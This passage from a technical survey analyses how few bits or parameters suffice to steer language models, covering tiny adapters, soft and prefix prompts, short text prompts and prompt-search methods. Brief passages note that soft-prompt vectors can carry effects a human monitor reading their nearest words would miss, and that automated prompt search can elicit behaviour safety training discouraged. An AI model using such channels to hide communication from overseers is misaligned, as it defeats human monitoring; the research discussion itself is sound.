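One possible reason is that Qwen saw similar problems, or the test problems themselves, during pretraining. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility and cite work on contaminated test sets. If so, a small adapter could produce a large gain by bringing out memorized solutions. The results of Morris and colleagues can't distinguish this explanation from a real difference in ability, and neither can those of Kulkarni and colleagues, who used the same public tests.

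Scarce rewards are another possible explanation. Early in training, Llama 3.1-8B solved 3% of its training problems, Mistral-7B 2% and DeepSeek-7B 1%. For each model, all four solutions received the same reward in at least 90% of the groups, so those groups provided no learning signal. A reward carries a full bit only when right and wrong answers are equally likely. At a success rate of 3%, it carries at most 0.19 bits, compared with 0.98 bits at Qwen2.5-7B's rate of 42%.

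Scarcity can't fully explain this, though, because LoRA at rank 32, trained with the same kind of reward, raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K by 18.9 points for Llama and 19.4 for Mistral. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that helpful changes exist for these two models but apparently lie outside TinyLoRA's random subspace. DeepSeek-7B gained only about two points on each test, even with LoRA.

Model size also seems to matter. Morris and colleagues report that larger Qwen models need fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of the score from full training, and they suggest that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful for many tasks. The 95% threshold has the same weakness as the 90% threshold for intrinsic dimension. A larger model can look easier to steer just because it starts closer to its fully trained score. In their table, the 7B model scores 91.7% on GSM8K after full training,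 which puts the threshold at 87.1%, but it already scores 88.2% with no trained numbers. The 3B model starts at 76.0% and would have to reach 82.7%.

Gains are a fairer measure, and they show the same pattern. Kulkarni and colleagues trained sixteen numbers for each of two Qwen base models, using the same MATH problems. On MATH-500, the 7B model gained 14.8 points and the 1.5B model gained 1.1. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes a similar pattern for supervised training with very little data. Fine-tuning on 29 reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions written by the model DeepSeek R1) recovered much of the reasoning performance in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse, although they got better at predicting the text of such traces.

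### From ten parameters to ten thousand

All the adapter results so far concern mathematics. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) covers several task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families. It measures how many randomly chosen parameters must be trained to close a given share of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. This is a stricter criterion than a percentage of the final score.

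Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. Half was the best case, but it agrees with the Qwen2.5-7B result above, where training sixteen numbers gave half of LoRA's gain. Both figures are upper bounds on the number of parameters needed.

The share of the gap closed follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose the curve is a function of the logarithm of the number of parameters, with half of the gap closed at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. The ratio of the closed part to the open part then goes from 1:1 to 19:1 as the number of parameters grows a hundredfold, so each tenfold increase multiplies the ratio by √19, or about 4.4. On this curve, 10 parameters would close 19% of the gap, 1,000 would close 81% and 100,000 would close 99%.

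*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* proposes a simplified picture in which each trained parameter helps encode which parts of the model's existing knowledge to use. If a task needed far more parameters than that selection requires, that would suggest training had to teach the model something new. *Bits That Count* studies the same distinction by measuring the information that training adds instead of counting parameters.

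The gap can mislead, as the GSM8K baseline did. A pretrained model may lose many points because it ignores the required answer format or keeps writing after the answer. If so, a few parameters could close half of the gap without making the model any better at the task.

### Searching for the numbers without gradients

Reinforcement learning works backward through the whole model to compute how each trained number should change. With four numbers or fewer, one can also treat the model as a black box, trying a setting, scoring it and then choosing the next. Kulkarni and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimization. Their program attaches an adapter, has the model attempt 256 training problems once each, and counts the right answers. It then fits a statistical model to all the scores so far, estimates the score of every untried setting and the uncertainty of each estimate, and uses both to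 pick the next setting.

Given the same objective as reinforcement learning, the search did at least as well with up to four numbers. With four numbers, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 10.3 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 6.9. Reinforcement learning had therefore not found the best values for the four numbers, and its results understate what they can do. The search's advantage for this model was gone at eight numbers, and at 256 the search did worse than reinforcement learning.

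The most dramatic comparison concerns greedy accuracy. Averaged over four model families and adapters with up to four numbers, the search overtook the final score of reinforcement learning after about 2,000 solutions, where a typical reinforcement learning run generated 101,000. Several details make this less impressive than a fiftyfold saving:

- The 2,000 leave out the sixteen trials with which each search begins. At 256 solutions each, they add 4,096, so the real total is about 6,000.
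- Reinforcement learning had gained only 1.1 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH-500, so there was little to overtake.
- The search optimized greedy accuracy directly, while reinforcement learning has to work with sampled solutions and optimized sampled accuracy.
- A complete search generated about 123,000 solutions, more than a reinforcement learning run, although it used only about 30% of the computation because it needs no backward pass.

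In the study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extra pretraining on mathematics, scored 41.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding. Two numbers found by the search raised this score by an average of 27.3 points over three runs. Part of the gain came from fixing a single fault. In many of its answers, the original model had repeated the same text until it ran out of space, so a very small change could repair many answers at once.

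When there is no such fault to repair, the number of trials the search needs rises quickly. A trial on 256 problems measures the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only to within about three points. Distinguishing two adapters whose success rates differ by one point takes around 61 trials of each, or about 31,200 solutions in all. A full search has about 497 trials to spread over all the settings it explores. On this model, the search ended up choosing adapters that had scored well by chance. With four trained numbers, the search estimated a gain of 2.3 points on the training problems, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 1.0 point.

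## Soft prompts: steering with tuned input vectors

Unlike an adapter, which changes what a model computes from its input, a soft prompt leaves the model unchanged and adds a few trained vectors before the user's text, where the words of an ordinary prompt would go. In 2021, a single vector was enough to get good results from a model with 11 billion parameters. That vector occupies the position of one token but contains thousands of trained numbers, so it takes many more bits to write down than a token does.

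### Training the vectors

A language model begins by looking up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. The later layers work only on these vectors. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put new vectors P before the vectors X of the input and trained them by gradient descent. They called this prompt tuning. Each training step has four parts:

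1. The frozen model processes P followed by X and computes the probability of the correct output Y.
2. The training program computes the loss, −log Pr(Y | P, X), which is small when that probability is high.
3. Backpropagation works back from the loss through every layer and finds how the loss would change with each number in P.
4. The optimizer adjusts the numbers in P and leaves the model's weights as they are.

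In T5-XXL, the largest model used, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of five vectors has 20,480. A text prompt can only use vectors from the embedding table, but a soft prompt can also use any point between them. This lets gradient descent adjust a soft prompt in small steps, which isn't possible with words. Training also requires access to the model's internals, so an advisor that only writes text can neither train a soft prompt nor send one.

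In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained vectors at every layer as well as at the input. At each layer, a transformer computes a key and a value for every position, which other positions use to read from it. Prefix tuning sets the keys and values of the added positions directly. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, so one prefix position takes 49,152 trained numbers, compared with 1,024 for one soft-prompt vector. Li and Liang found direct training unstable, so they trained a larger network to generate the prefix and discarded that network afterward.

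Prefix tuning trained 0.1% as many numbers as full training and did about as well at turning data tables into sentences. It did slightly worse at summarizing news articles, scoring 35.05 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, while full training scored 37.25.

In a model where each position attends only to earlier ones, every soft prompt is equivalent to a fixed prefix. The prompt comes first, so the user's text can't affect it, and its keys and values are the same for every input. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves this layer by layer and shows that the argument fails in encoders whose positions also attend to later ones. T5 has such an encoder, so a soft prompt's keys and values in the upper layers can vary with the input, unlike those of a fixed prefix.

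### Larger models need fewer vectors

Lester and colleagues tested five sizes of T5 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. In small models, prompt tuning did much worse than full training. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and it disappeared in T5-XXL, where full training changed over 20,000 times as many numbers as prompt tuning did. Prompt tuning also far outperformed the written prompts of the time. T5-Large with a soft prompt beat GPT-3, a model over 220 times larger, with a written prompt that included a few examples.

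These results used 100 vectors. When Lester and colleagues tried 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors, most models needed more than one to do well, but T5-XXL gave strong results with one. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of methods for training few parameters, reports from the same experiments that T5-Large stopped improving at 20 vectors and that T5-XXL scored the same with 5 as with 150.

Part of this saving comes from counting vectors, which are longer in larger models. A vector in T5-Large has 1,024 numbers, so 20 of them contain 20,480 numbers, as many as five vectors in T5-XXL. T5-XXL's strong result with a single vector of 4,096 numbers is better evidence that larger models need fewer tuned numbers. It agrees with the fall in intrinsic dimension that Aghajanyan and colleagues found.

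Prompt tuning also depended on how the model had been pretrained. T5 originally learned to fill gaps in text, and every output it was trained to produce began with a special marker. Only two of the five sizes of the original model, including T5-XXL, worked well with soft prompts. On many tasks the middle sizes never produced a valid answer and scored zero. Lester and colleagues fixed this by training the models to continue ordinary text for up to 100,000 more steps, 10% as many as in the original pretraining.

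Freezing the weights sometimes helped with unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, T5-XXL scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks when only a soft prompt was tuned and 54.3 when all the weights were. Prompt tuning also did better on three of the other five test sets, by at most 1.2 points, and slightly worse on two.

Finding the vectors takes far more computation than using them. Each prompt took 30,000 training steps of 32 examples, or 960,000 examples including repeats.

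### One space for many tasks

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked in *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning* whether soft prompts for different tasks share a structure that would allow a shorter description. They used BART-Base, a 139-million-parameter model, and 120 language tasks with 16 or 32 training examples each. For each task, they trained a prompt of 100 vectors, or 76,800 numbers.

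They then trained an autoencoder on the prompts from 100 of the tasks. One part compresses a prompt to 250 numbers, and another part, the decoder, expands them back into a full prompt. The training rewarded both accurate reconstruction and good performance on the tasks. Finally, they froze the decoder and trained only its 250 input numbers for each task.

With new training examples for the 100 tasks, this recovered 97% of the performance of ordinary prompt tuning. On the 20 tasks that the autoencoder was not trained on, it recovered 83%. Decoders trained only on classification tasks worked poorly on other kinds of task, and vice versa.

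The percentages are ratios of scores, so they have the same weakness as the 90% threshold for intrinsic dimension. This affects the 43 classification tasks most, because a constant answer scores close to zero on most tasks that require writing text.

The count of 250 numbers also excludes the decoder, which the sender and receiver must both have. So the 83% on unseen tasks is the more informative figure, since the decoder was not trained on those tasks.

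Qin and colleagues also found a sign that the 250-dimensional space contained better prompts than training found. When they compressed and reconstructed the prompts of the 100 tasks, the reconstructed prompts scored close to 100% of what ordinary prompt tuning achieved. When they instead trained the 250 numbers from a random start on the same examples, the scores were lower.

### What a prefix does to attention

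Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived a limit on how a prefix can change a model. It concerns attention, the step in which each position collects information from other positions. Position i gives each position j a score, and the model turns the scores into shares:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(scoreᵢᵣ).

The output tᵢ is the average of the positions' value vectors, weighted by these shares. A prefix vector adds one term to the sum below the line and leaves every term above it unchanged. If the prefix receives the share aᵢ and has the value vector v₀, the new shares and output are

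A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ,

t′ᵢ = (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ + aᵢ v₀.

A position might give 60% of its attention to one word and 20% to another. If a prefix takes half the attention, the two words get 30% and 10%, still a ratio of three to one. The prefix has only scaled down the original output and added a fixed vector to it. Full training can change that ratio, so it can make the model attend to different words. A longer prefix can add vectors in more directions, but in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the mix of these vectors hardly varied with the input.

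They tested the consequences on small transformers they had pretrained. One learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Training all its weights then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning a one-vector prefix instead gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that.

Another model learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model picked each about a quarter of the time. Tuning a one-vector prefix for a given task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. Choosing one of four equally likely tasks takes only two bits, so almost everything needed to do the task was already in the model.

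Prefixes can also combine skills. With twelve prefix vectors, a deeper model pretrained on the same four tasks reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding one, a combination absent from its pretraining. It reached 1% on counting how often each digit occurs. In a four-layer model, a LoRA adapter reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%. Because the parameter counts were equal, the difference came from where the parameters acted.

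These equations describe a single layer with fixed inputs. The added vector becomes part of the next layer's input, where it can make a later position attend more or less to a given word. But Petrov and colleagues show that, unlike full training, it can't change the rule by which two positions match each other. When a model generates a long answer, its own earlier words also become input, so a prefix that changes the first few words also changes what the model attends to in the rest of the answer.

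Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how strict the limit is in large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and more so when they were longer, although prefix tuning performed poorly. Its equation for one layer has the same form as the one above, so the disagreement is probably about deeper layers, or about whether attention that moves to the prefix counts as a change of pattern. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use a Bayesian account of prompting to derive limits that only changes to the weights can overcome.

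If prompts mostly bring out skills a model already has, a prompt that makes a safety-trained model misbehave is evidence that the training hid the unwanted skill without removing it. Petrov and colleagues draw this conclusion from the success of adversarial prompts.

### Transformers that a prompt can program

Several mathematical results seem to contradict this limit. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere if it has the right prefix. Their construction starts from the sum

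h(x) = Σₖ exp(λ⟨x, pₖ⟩) vₖ.

Each pₖ marks a point on the sphere, and vₖ sets the output for inputs near that point. The product ⟨x, pₖ⟩ is largest when x is close to pₖ, and a larger λ makes each point's influence more local. With enough points, the sum can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. In effect, the prefix stores a table of outputs, and the attention head interpolates between them.

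The two results are compatible because the limit applies to any given pretrained transformer, while the universality proof uses weights designed for the method. The prefix also stores the function, so attention among the user's words never has to change. In the single-head proof, the input has only one position, so there are no other words to attend to. For longer inputs, the proof uses a deeper transformer whose designed weights combine the positions. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives both kinds of result, constructing a universal transformer and describing datasets that weaker transformers can't learn through prompt tuning.

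In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026), Hsu and Lai relax the requirement of specially designed weights. They prove that even one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions when given a suitable soft prompt. They construct the prompt by solving linear equations, but it may have to be long and contain large numbers, and the network may have to be wide. An untrained network has no learned skills for the prompt to elicit, so the prompt must supply all the information about the function.

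Ordinary training may not find such a prompt even if one exists. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes for a GPT-2 with random weights, and they did barely better than always giving the most common answer.

The theoretical prompts can also be enormous. The prefix length that Petrov, Torr and Bibi prove sufficient for an error of at most ε grows as ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²), where m is the dimension of the sphere. For m = 8, the smallest dimension their theorem covers, the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies this length by more than 10¹¹³. The length is an upper bound, and much shorter prefixes may be enough. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues calculate in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) that another construction would need a prompt size above 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to store just two input-output pairs.

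Meyer and colleagues also prove that, for every transformer, the number of arbitrary input-output pairs a prompt can make the model reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. If the prompt's vectors have a maximum size, that number has an upper limit, however long the prompt is.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right text prompt. The transformer works like an interpreter for a programming language, with the prompt as the program, so a complicated function may need a long prompt.

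### How much text fits in one vector

A token from LLaMA-7B's 32,000-token vocabulary carries at most 15 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number, more than four thousand times as much. Petrov and colleagues (2023) show that a transformer could in principle use this extra capacity. They construct one in which a single input vector can select any of the Vᴺ possible sequences of N tokens from a vocabulary of size V, whereas a single token can select one of at most V sequences.

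They also tried this on LLaMA-7B. Starting from each of the 32,000 tokens in turn produced 24,426 different continuations. Varying one input vector instead produced 46,812 different ten-token sequences, which is a modest increase, but the search was only partial.

A more direct test is to train a vector so that a frozen model reproduces a particular text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) did this for several language models. The most text reproduced from one vector was the 1,568 tokens in the title, or roughly a thousand words. The amount of text a model could reproduce grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, in line with the linear limit that Meyer and colleagues prove. Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector.

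These results let us estimate roughly how many bits a vector can deliver. The vector only has to supply what the model can't predict. If that came to three bits per token, a vector for 1,568 tokens would deliver about 4,700 bits. Even if every token needed the full 17 bits of Llama's larger vocabulary, 448 tokens would need about 7,600 bits. A vector in Llama-3.2-1B takes up 32,768 bits at 16 bits per number, so the text would use less than a quarter of them.

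The single vector that steered T5-XXL could therefore have held pages of instructions, so its success doesn't show that a message the size of one token can specify a task. The vector may have needed far less information than that, since the 250 numbers of Qin and colleagues suggest that soft prompts have a lot of unused space.

### Reading a soft prompt by its nearest words

Soft prompts contain no words, but Lester and colleagues found some apparent meaning in them by looking up the vocabulary tokens closest to each vector. The five nearest tokens were often closely related, such as several forms of the word "technology". Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, often lay near words like "science" and "engineering", and about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science. But the nearest words made little sense when read in order.

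*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposes that such readings can be completely misleading. It hypothesizes that for any task and any unrelated text, some soft prompt does the task almost as well as the best one while its nearest words spell out that text. A prompt that makes a model classify film reviews could then read as an instruction to translate them. Training from different random starts produces different vectors for the same task, and their nearest words often seem irrelevant. That supports part of the hypothesis, though the claim about *any* text is much stronger.

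The bit counts make the hypothesis plausible. Identifying the nearest of 32,000 tokens takes 15 bits, while storing the vector takes tens of thousands. Many different vectors therefore have the same nearest token, so training can change the vector, and with it the model's behavior, without changing the words an observer would read.

If one AI system could send vectors to another, a person monitoring the exchange by translating the vectors into words could miss what they do. If the systems used text instead, that person would see exactly the tokens the receiving system gets, although their effect may still be hard to predict.

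## Short text prompts: how far they reach and what it costs to find them

A text prompt consists of tokens from the executor's vocabulary, which puts an upper limit on the number of bits in an advisor's message. The actual number is often much smaller because ordinary language is predictable.

### Two prices for one instruction

Specifying one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂ V bits. For a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 17 bits per token, or 170 bits for a ten-token prompt. The instruction "Let's think step by step." is seven tokens in a typical tokenizer, so specifying it token by token takes about 119 bits.

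The other price is the prompt's code length under a language model, where a token of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. The probabilities in this example are invented, but their sizes are plausible:

| Token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Let | 1/256 | 8 |
| 's | 1/4 | 2 |
| think | 1/64 | 6 |
| step | 1/64 | 6 |
| by | 1/2 | 1 |
| step | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 24 bits, a fifth of the first figure. At the 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character that Kolmogorov reported for literary text, the instruction's 25 characters would take 23 to 35 bits. The true number may be somewhat higher, because a prompt has no earlier text to make its first words predictable. Either method also needs a few more bits to tell the receiver where the message ends.

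Only text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits this way. Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary take at least 17 bits each on average under any model, and usually more. Automated searches often produce strings that look random, so encoding each token by its vocabulary index suits them better. A sender can always use the shorter of the two codes and add one bit to indicate which.

### What happened to "Let's think step by step"

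Kojima, Gu and colleagues made this sentence famous in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They put it where the model's answer would begin, let the model write out its reasoning, then used a second phrase to ask for the final answer. They mostly tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

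They also compared sixteen phrases on MultiArith, including these:

| Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |

All nine phrases that encouraged reasoning scored at least 45.7%, and the other seven scored at most 18.8%. The word "First" and a comma, two tokens, did almost as well as the full sentence. Many different phrases can therefore trigger the same behavior, so selecting the behavior takes fewer bits than selecting one particular sentence.

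The phrase elicited an ability the model already had. It did little for small models, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. A far longer prompt with eight worked examples raised GSM8K accuracy to 48.7%, only eight points higher than the phrase did.

Some of the study's baselines depended heavily on how the prompt asked for the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, changing only the answer phrase raised the baseline score without reasoning from 12.7% to 54.3%. With the first phrase, the model presumably often failed to answer yes or no. The same change raised the MultiArith baseline only to 22.7%, so the large gain on arithmetic was real.

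Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so telling them to "think step by step" adds little. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models write step-by-step solutions without a prompt, and suggests that asking for them may interfere with the model's own reasoning. The Decoder reported that OpenAI advised users to avoid the phrase with its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out process instructions unless the exact steps matter.

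A phrase might still affect how long a model thinks. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling reasoning models to "think hard". In its example, ChatGPT-5 incorrectly counted 77 references in less than five seconds, but reached the correct count in a new conversation after about 400 seconds. The example shows that thinking time can vary greatly, but it isn't a controlled test of the phrase. The guide also cites evidence that step-by-step prompts lowered reasoning models' scores on tasks from cognitive psychology.

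### Which outputs a short prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied prompts with control theory, the branch of engineering that asks where a control signal can take a system. They start from a fixed text x₀, which the sender can't change, and place a prompt u before it. The reachable set for prompts of at most k tokens is

Rᵏ(x₀) = {y : some prompt u of at most k tokens makes the model continue u + x₀ with y}.

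The model uses greedy decoding, so each prompt leads to one output. The experiments used an automated search for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b or Llama-7b produce a single chosen token, y, after a short passage from Wikipedia.

The search succeeded for over 97% of 5,000 passages when the target was the token that came next in the article, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely. These targets are fairly easy because the model often assigns them a high probability already. When Bhargava and colleagues drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, the search succeeded only 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. Still, some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

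These percentages are lower limits, because a better search might find prompts that this one missed. Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a single attention layer. If the fixed text pushes the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it, and the largest possible correction grows at most in proportion to k. Automated search can also find strings that bring out behavior a model's training discouraged.

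A short prompt that can control one token can't necessarily control a long output. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each token takes 16 bits to specify, and a ten-token prompt of 160 bits controlled an output of 16 bits. A 100-token answer takes 1,600 bits to specify. There are 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible answers of that length but only about 2¹⁶⁰ ten-token prompts, so those prompts can produce at most a tiny fraction of the answers.

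Each prompt in the experiment also had to work for only one passage, which the search program had in advance. An executor that works for hours reads files, error messages and replies that the advisor may never have seen, and everything it writes becomes part of its own input. Bhargava and colleagues leave longer outputs, conversations and tool use to future work.

But an advisor rarely needs to dictate every token. "Book the cheaper flight" leaves the executor to choose thousands of tokens, and many different sequences lead to the same booking. The single-token results therefore don't show how much an advisor can influence a long task. They don't establish that a short prompt can keep an executor following the advisor's instructions throughout, but the counting argument above doesn't rule it out.

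### Why a tuned prompt also works on new examples

People often try many prompts on the same examples and keep the best, which risks choosing a prompt that works well only on those examples. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt's code length to explain why this risk is often small.

They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To build a classifier, one writes a short description for each class, and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose description fits it best. Let r be the classifier's error on n training images and R its error on new images of the same kind. There are K classes, and each description has L tokens from a vocabulary of V. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training images,

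R ≤ r + √[(L K log V + log(1/δ)) / (2n)].

In this formula, L K log V is the information needed to specify the whole set of descriptions from the vocabulary. The logarithms are natural, so one bit counts as 0.69. As in the bound of Aghajanyan and colleagues, the guarantee is useful only if this quantity is small compared with n.

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the vocabulary price with one based on a prior, a probability distribution over prompts that one fixes before looking at the training data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) With a language model as the prior, which gives the prompt θ probability P(θ), the bound becomes

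R ≤ r + √[(log(1/P(θ)) + log(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)].

The term log(1/P(θ)) is the prompt's code length under the language model. A prompt that does well on the training examples and has high probability under that model will therefore probably do well on new ones.

Handwritten prompts on ImageNet had a training error of 24.3% and an error of 25.6% on new images. The vocabulary bound was 44.8%, and the PAC-Bayes bound, with LLaMA-7B as the prior, was 31.9%. Akinwande and colleagues list earlier bounds of 93% and higher for trained ImageNet networks when the prior didn't depend on the data.

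The two ImageNet bounds also give a rough measurement of how many bits the prompts take under each encoding. If the bounds used all of the roughly 1.28 million training images, the prompts took about 155,000 bits under the vocabulary encoding and about 21,000 bits under the language-model encoding, or 155 and 21 bits for each of the 1,000 class descriptions. The ratio of about seven is somewhat larger than the ratio of five in the invented example above.

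The same formula shows when the guarantee fails. Suppose someone tunes an instruction on 1,000 examples and δ is 5%. If the chosen instruction takes 24 bits to specify, its error on new examples is at most 12 percentage points above its training error. A 3,000-bit instruction, perhaps a page of text, would get a margin of more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that with few examples, the large number of possible prompts can make bounds with uninformative priors useless.

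Short prompts also can't memorize many training labels. Akinwande and colleagues searched for five-token descriptions of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 after randomly changing some of the training labels. As they changed more labels, accuracy fell on both the training images and new ones. Ten five-token descriptions take about 780 bits, while 50,000 random labels take about 166,000, so the prompts could not have stored the labels.

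The bound doesn't explain why a good short prompt exists, which depends on what CLIP learned from its training data. OpenAI hasn't disclosed that data, and if it included the images used for tuning, the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. The experiments cover only image classification, although the formula works for any text prompt whose outputs are scored right or wrong.

The bound covers every possible prompt at once, so it holds no matter how many prompts someone tried before choosing one. It therefore doesn't measure how much work the search took.

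### Selection, blind search and running time

The simplest search is to generate n candidate prompts, score them and keep the best. Choosing one of n candidates supplies at most log₂ n bits, so sixteen candidates give at most 4 bits and a million give at most 20. Selection makes any given prompt at most n times as likely as it was under the process that generated the candidates. If each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of being good, the best of a hundred has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

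Some of those bits describe luck rather than quality. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how much the winner of k candidates appears to improve when none of them is really better than the original:

apparent gain ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k).

Here n is the number of test examples, and σ is the standard deviation of the per-example difference between the two prompts' scores. With 100 examples, nine candidates and the measured σ of 0.181, the formula gives an apparent gain of 3.8 points. In that run, the winner gained 1.3 points on the examples used for selection and lost 0.8 on new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Another optimizer in the study gained 6.0 points during selection but only 0.4 on new examples.

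Blind search quickly becomes impractical as the message gets longer. If exactly one b-bit message works and each failure reveals nothing about the others, finding it takes on the order of 2ᵇ trials. For the 24-bit instruction, that is about 17 million. Drawing its seven tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary would take about 2¹¹⁹ trials, or 7 × 10³⁵. A language model that proposes fluent candidates therefore shortens both the search and the message.

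The search is usually much easier than this, for two reasons. First, many messages may work, as nine of the sixteen phrases did for Kojima and colleagues. If a fraction f of the candidates work, about 1/f trials are enough. Second, partly correct messages may score higher than entirely wrong ones, so the search can improve a message one piece at a time. Akinwande and colleagues built their class descriptions one token at a time, trying every token in CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 and keeping the best. For ten descriptions of five tokens each, this takes about 2.5 million trials, compared with 49,408⁵⁰ for trying every combination.

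Kolmogorov complexity ignores all of this work. A short program could try every seven-token prompt on a set of examples and print the best, so the best prompt has a short description even if no computer could ever finish the search. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = minimum, over programs p that print x, of [length of p in bits + log₂(running time of p)].

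Levin's measure adds one bit to a program's length for each doubling of its running time. The program that tries every seven-token prompt makes 2¹¹⁹ trials, which adds at least 119 bits. Listing the seven tokens would give a smaller total.

The measure corresponds to an actual search in which a computer runs all programs side by side, giving each program of ℓ bits a 1/2^ℓ share of the time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^ℓ × t steps in total. The base-2 logarithm of that total is ℓ + log₂ t. Testing a prompt on 100 problems with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2^49 operations, assuming 300-token solutions and two operations per parameter for each token. A blind search over 24-bit messages would therefore take about 2^73 operations. Most of these could be avoided if failed prompts gave useful feedback.

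### Prompt search with written feedback

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a search program that uses such feedback. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that make one or more calls to a language model, each with its own prompt. It counts its work in rollouts, where one rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and repeats these steps:

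1. It picks a prompt from the pool of candidates, favoring those with the best score on many individual tasks.
2. It runs the system on a few training tasks and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
3. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA tests the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the score improves, it adds the prompt to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set.

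GEPA can keep a prompt in its pool even if it is best on only a few tasks, so the search doesn't use its whole budget refining a single idea. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. Across four tasks, keeping these prompts raised the average gain to 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt so far.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the adapter experiments, which had 24,000 rollouts per task. The results for the open model Qwen3 8B were:

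| Task | Before | GEPA | GRPO | GEPA's rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 62.3 | 43.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 52.3 | 38.7 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 38.6 | 35.9 | 3,593 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 1,839 |
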